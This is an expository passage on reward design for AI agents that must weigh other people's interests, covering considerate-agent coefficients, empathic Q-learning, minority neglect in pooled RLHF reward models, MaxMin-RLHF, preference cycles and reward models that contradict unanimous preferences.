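Here V(s′) is the return that whoever acts next can expect if the agent leaves the world in state s′. The agent may not know who that will be or what they want, so P(V) assigns a probability to each possible value function V. The caring coefficient α_1 weights the agent's own reward, and α_2 weights the others' expected returns.

Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues tested the idea in a simulated kitchen, where a cook loses 1 point for every action. They compared an agent that takes the next cook into account with one that accounts only for its current task and one that plans as if it will do the next cook's task itself. The table lists the agent's extra steps, then the next cook's.

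| Task | Own task only | Imagines itself as the next cook | Considers the next cook |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salad | 0; next cook cannot finish | 1; 0 | 1; 0 |
| Peanut | 0; next cook cannot finish | 1; next cook cannot finish | 2; 0 |
| Salt | 0; next cook cannot finish | 1; 1 | 1; 0 |
| Cookies | 0; 0 | 1; −2 | 1; −2 |

In the salad task, closing the fridge takes one step and saves the remaining food. In the peanut task, the next cook has an allergy that the agent does not have, so an agent that imagines itself in the kitchen later wipes the surfaces but does not disinfect them. In the salt task, a tall agent that thinks of its own convenience leaves the salt on a shelf that the shorter cook takes longer to reach. In the cookie task, the agent turns on the oven before leaving, which takes it one step and saves the next cook two.

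Making an agent care more about others can leave the group worse off. In a second environment, agents needed a shared key to build boxes. With α_2 = 0, the first agent left with the key, and the second could not build anything. With a small positive α_2, the first agent returned the key, which reduced its own reward only slightly. With larger values, it also carried materials for the second agent, which reduced its own reward so much that the average reward fell. This follows from the weighted sum, since with α_1 = 1, α_2 = 5 and no discounting, an agent will take up to five extra steps to save another agent one.

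When other agents' interests conflict, the separate coefficient given to each determines who loses. In one example, agent 2 has a garden on the shortest path to the exit and loses 20 whenever someone walks through it. Agent 1 walks through the garden if agent 2's coefficient is 0 and goes round it if the coefficient is 1. If the coefficient is 10, agent 1 also takes a loss of 50 to build a fence, because agent 3's later walk through the garden would count as a loss of 200. The fence protects agent 2 but makes agent 3 take the longer way.

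Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues also compare three ways of counting the others' prospects, in an example where six agents all want to play with a doll. If the first agent maximises the others' average prospects, it leaves the doll near the majority. If it maximises the worst prospect, it leaves the doll where the furthest agent's walk is as short as possible. Under the third rule, which counts losses compared with the starting state but gives no credit for gains, the agent leaves the doll where it was because moving it would harm agent 6.

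In A and B's room, the third rule would keep the temperature wherever it started between 18 and 24 degrees, since any change harms one of them. This favors whoever benefits from the starting temperature. If the room starts at 23 degrees, B's loss stays at 25, although cooling the room to 21 would reduce B's loss by 16 and increase A's by only 8.

In an earlier version of the paper, Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021) extend the method to agents who act at the same time. At every step, the learning agent receives a weighted share of the rewards it expects the others to get. This would give an agent in a workshop a reason to return a tool as soon as it no longer needs it.

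The method depends on a good estimate of what others value, and a wrong estimate can make the agent harmful. The agent may also avoid finishing its task if it would be penalized for the state it leaves behind. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues prove that the agent will not avoid finishing under the first way of counting if future rewards are not discounted, every step gives the agent a negative reward, and some policy always finishes the task. They have no general method for choosing coefficients when the agents' rewards have different scales.

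### Judging others by one's own reward

An agent that doesn't know what others want could ask what it would want in their place. Bussmann, Heinerman and Lehman (2019), in *Towards Empathic Deep Q-Learning*, turn this version of the golden rule into a learning method. After each action, the agent constructs an imaginary state in which it has swapped places with the other agent. It then estimates the value of that state from its own past rewards. To choose its next actions, it learns the value

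β · (value of its own position) + (1 − β) · (value of the other's position, by its own standards).

The number β measures selfishness. At β = 1 the method is ordinary Q-learning.

Bussmann and colleagues first tested a robot that shared a room with a cat. The robot received a reward of 1 for every step it survived, and either could harm the other in a collision. A selfish robot often harmed the cat, which removed the only danger in the room. Less selfish robots harmed the cat less, but they learned more slowly and survived for fewer steps early in training. They could recognise the harm to the cat because collisions had also harmed them.

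In a second test, a robot and a human collected nine batteries. Each collector's first battery was worth 1, the second 0.9, and so on. The human's first battery was worth more than the robot's fifth, so a robot whose reward counted both collectors' gains had a reason to leave some for the human. The split was most equal at β = 0.5. At β = 0.25, the robot took fewer batteries than the human.

In both tests, the two parties had similar needs. If A's heating program used this method in the room, it would judge B's comfort by A's utility. It would count a change from 21 to 24 degrees as a gain of 9 for B, but B's utility would fall from −9 to −36. The program would choose 24 degrees at every value of β, so making it less selfish would not help B. Bussmann and colleagues recognise that people may disagree about whether a food is delicious or disgusting, and suggest combining the method with ways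 of learning what others want. They did not test the method on agents with different tastes.

### One reward model for many people

Developers often train a language model on a single reward, but its answers affect many people. None of these people receive the reward, and their preferences affect it only through annotators' pooled comparisons.

Pooling preference data from different groups gives each group a weight equal to its share of the data. Suppose 80 per cent of the comparisons come from a group that prefers answer 1 to answer 2 nine times out of ten, and the rest come from a group that prefers it two times out of ten. In the pooled data, answer 1 wins 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 76 per cent of the time. A reward model that predicts this figure perfectly is 14 percentage points off for the majority and 56 points off for the minority. Collecting more comparisons from the same mixture of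 people doesn't reduce either error.

*MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) derives a lower bound on how far a language model trained on a shared reward falls short of what each group would want. The bound is higher for groups with unusual preferences and for groups with a small share of the data. The result assumes that the difference between two answers' rewards determines how often a group prefers one to the other, that rewards are linear in a fixed set of features, and that training penalises the model for moving away from its starting point.

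They also trained single reward models on data from two groups, using GPT-4 to simulate the annotators. As one group grew, the models became much worse at predicting the other group's choices.

| Majority to minority | Accuracy for the majority | Accuracy for the minority |
|---|---|---|
| 1 : 1 | 66.8% | 70.4% |
| 2 : 1 | 72.8% | 48.8% |
| 6 : 1 | 72.4% | 45.2% |
| 10 : 1 | 71.6% | 42.0% |

A developer could easily miss this. If the test users were mixed 10:1, like the training data, overall accuracy would be about 69 per cent, the same as with equal groups.

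*MaxMin-RLHF* uses several reward models. It assigns each annotator to the reward model that best predicts that person's choices, refits the models, and repeats. While training the language model, it improves the answers for whichever group currently scores lowest. On one set of preferences, the resulting model's answers beat the untrained model's 57.5 per cent of the time by one group's standards and 60 per cent by the other's. A model trained on a single reward, from data split 10 : 1 between the groups, scored 55.1 and 45.1 per cent. GPT-4 judged these comparisons, on only 50 prompts.

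In an earlier experiment with the small model GPT-2, four fifths of the data favoured positive film reviews and one fifth favoured short ones. Training with a single reward produced positive but long reviews, while the new method produced reviews that were both positive and short. This shows that a single reward can neglect a minority even when satisfying it would take little away from the majority. The experiment is weaker evidence about real conflicts, because one review can please both groups. The method also has to compare the groups' scores to find the lowest. Comparisons between answers don't fix the zero point of each group's reward, so which group counts as worst off depends partly on where the developer sets it.

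### Majorities that go in circles

A developer might stop trying to satisfy every group and require only that the reward agree with the majority on each pair of answers. Dong and Yu's point about pooled judgements implies that no reward can do this when the majority preferences form a cycle. In *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) show that cycles are the only obstacle and ask how often they occur.

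If three annotators each rank three answers at random, 12 of the 6³ = 216 possible combinations of rankings produce a cycle in the majority's preferences, or about 6 per cent. Liu and colleagues prove that with at least three annotators, the probability of at least one cycle approaches 1 exponentially fast as the number of answers grows. They assume each annotator has a strict ranking of all the answers, drawn at random from a family of distributions that includes the uniform one. A language model can give a huge number of answers to most prompts, so on these assumptions a reward can almost never match the majority's preferences exactly. However, a single cycle rules out an exact match even if it involves only answers that nobody would choose, in which case it may do little harm in practice.

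An alternative called Nash learning from human feedback uses no reward model. Two language models compete, each trained to give the answer that people are more likely to prefer. If one answer beats every other by a majority, the best strategy is always to give that answer. Otherwise, the models randomise over several answers. In a cycle of three answers, each would appear a third of the time, so every annotator would sometimes get their favourite.

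Liu and colleagues also prove that an answer that beats all others becomes rare as the number of answers grows. With three annotators, its probability falls roughly in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of answers. They present this as good news for minorities, since the model then keeps varying its answers. But the result requires bounded weights in the random model, so an annotator always has some minimum chance of disagreeing with the rest on any pair of answers. This is plausible when annotators compare two poems, but not when they compare a correct sum with a wrong one. When a majority agrees on one best answer, Nash learning gives the minority's preferences no weight.

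### When the reward goes against everyone

A reward model can misrank two answers even when everyone agrees which is better. Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, study reward models trained in the standard way, by minimising a total penalty for mismatches with pairwise comparisons. Ge and colleagues had already shown that a linear reward model of this kind may give answer B a higher reward than answer A although every voter prefers A.

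Hollender and Kraiczy explain the cause with a single voter and three answers. Suppose the answers have two features, with values (1, 0) for answer a, (0, 0) for b and (−0.01, 0.01) for c. The voter gives the first feature a weight of 0.1 and the second a weight of 1, so the answers score 0.1, 0 and 0.009, and c is better than b. The reward model also has two weights, but their squares must add up to 1. Minimizing the penalty puts almost all the weight on the first feature, which separates a from the others by a wide margin. The rewards are then about 1, 0 and −0.01, so b ranks above c. This error adds very little to the penalty because b and c are similar.

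With several voters, no explicit limit on the weights is necessary. Fitting penalizes large differences in reward whenever a voter disagrees with them, so disagreement restricts the reward model much as an explicit limit would. In the main proof, two thirds of the voters disagree with the other third about every pair of answers except one. The fitted reward ranks that pair in the opposite order to the one all the voters prefer. Conflict over some outcomes can therefore lead to a choice between others that is worse for everyone.

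A more flexible reward model does not always prevent the failure. Hollender and Kraiczy prove that it can still occur with polynomials of any fixed degree and with small neural networks whose weights are bounded. Changing the data can help. They show that a linear reward model respects unanimous preferences if the compared answers differ in every direction equally often and always by the same amount, though it may still go against a majority.

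These voters are principles, such as helpfulness and honesty, and each ranks answers by a linear score. The guarantee is more useful for a few principles than for a large population, because the more people compare two answers, the less often they all agree.
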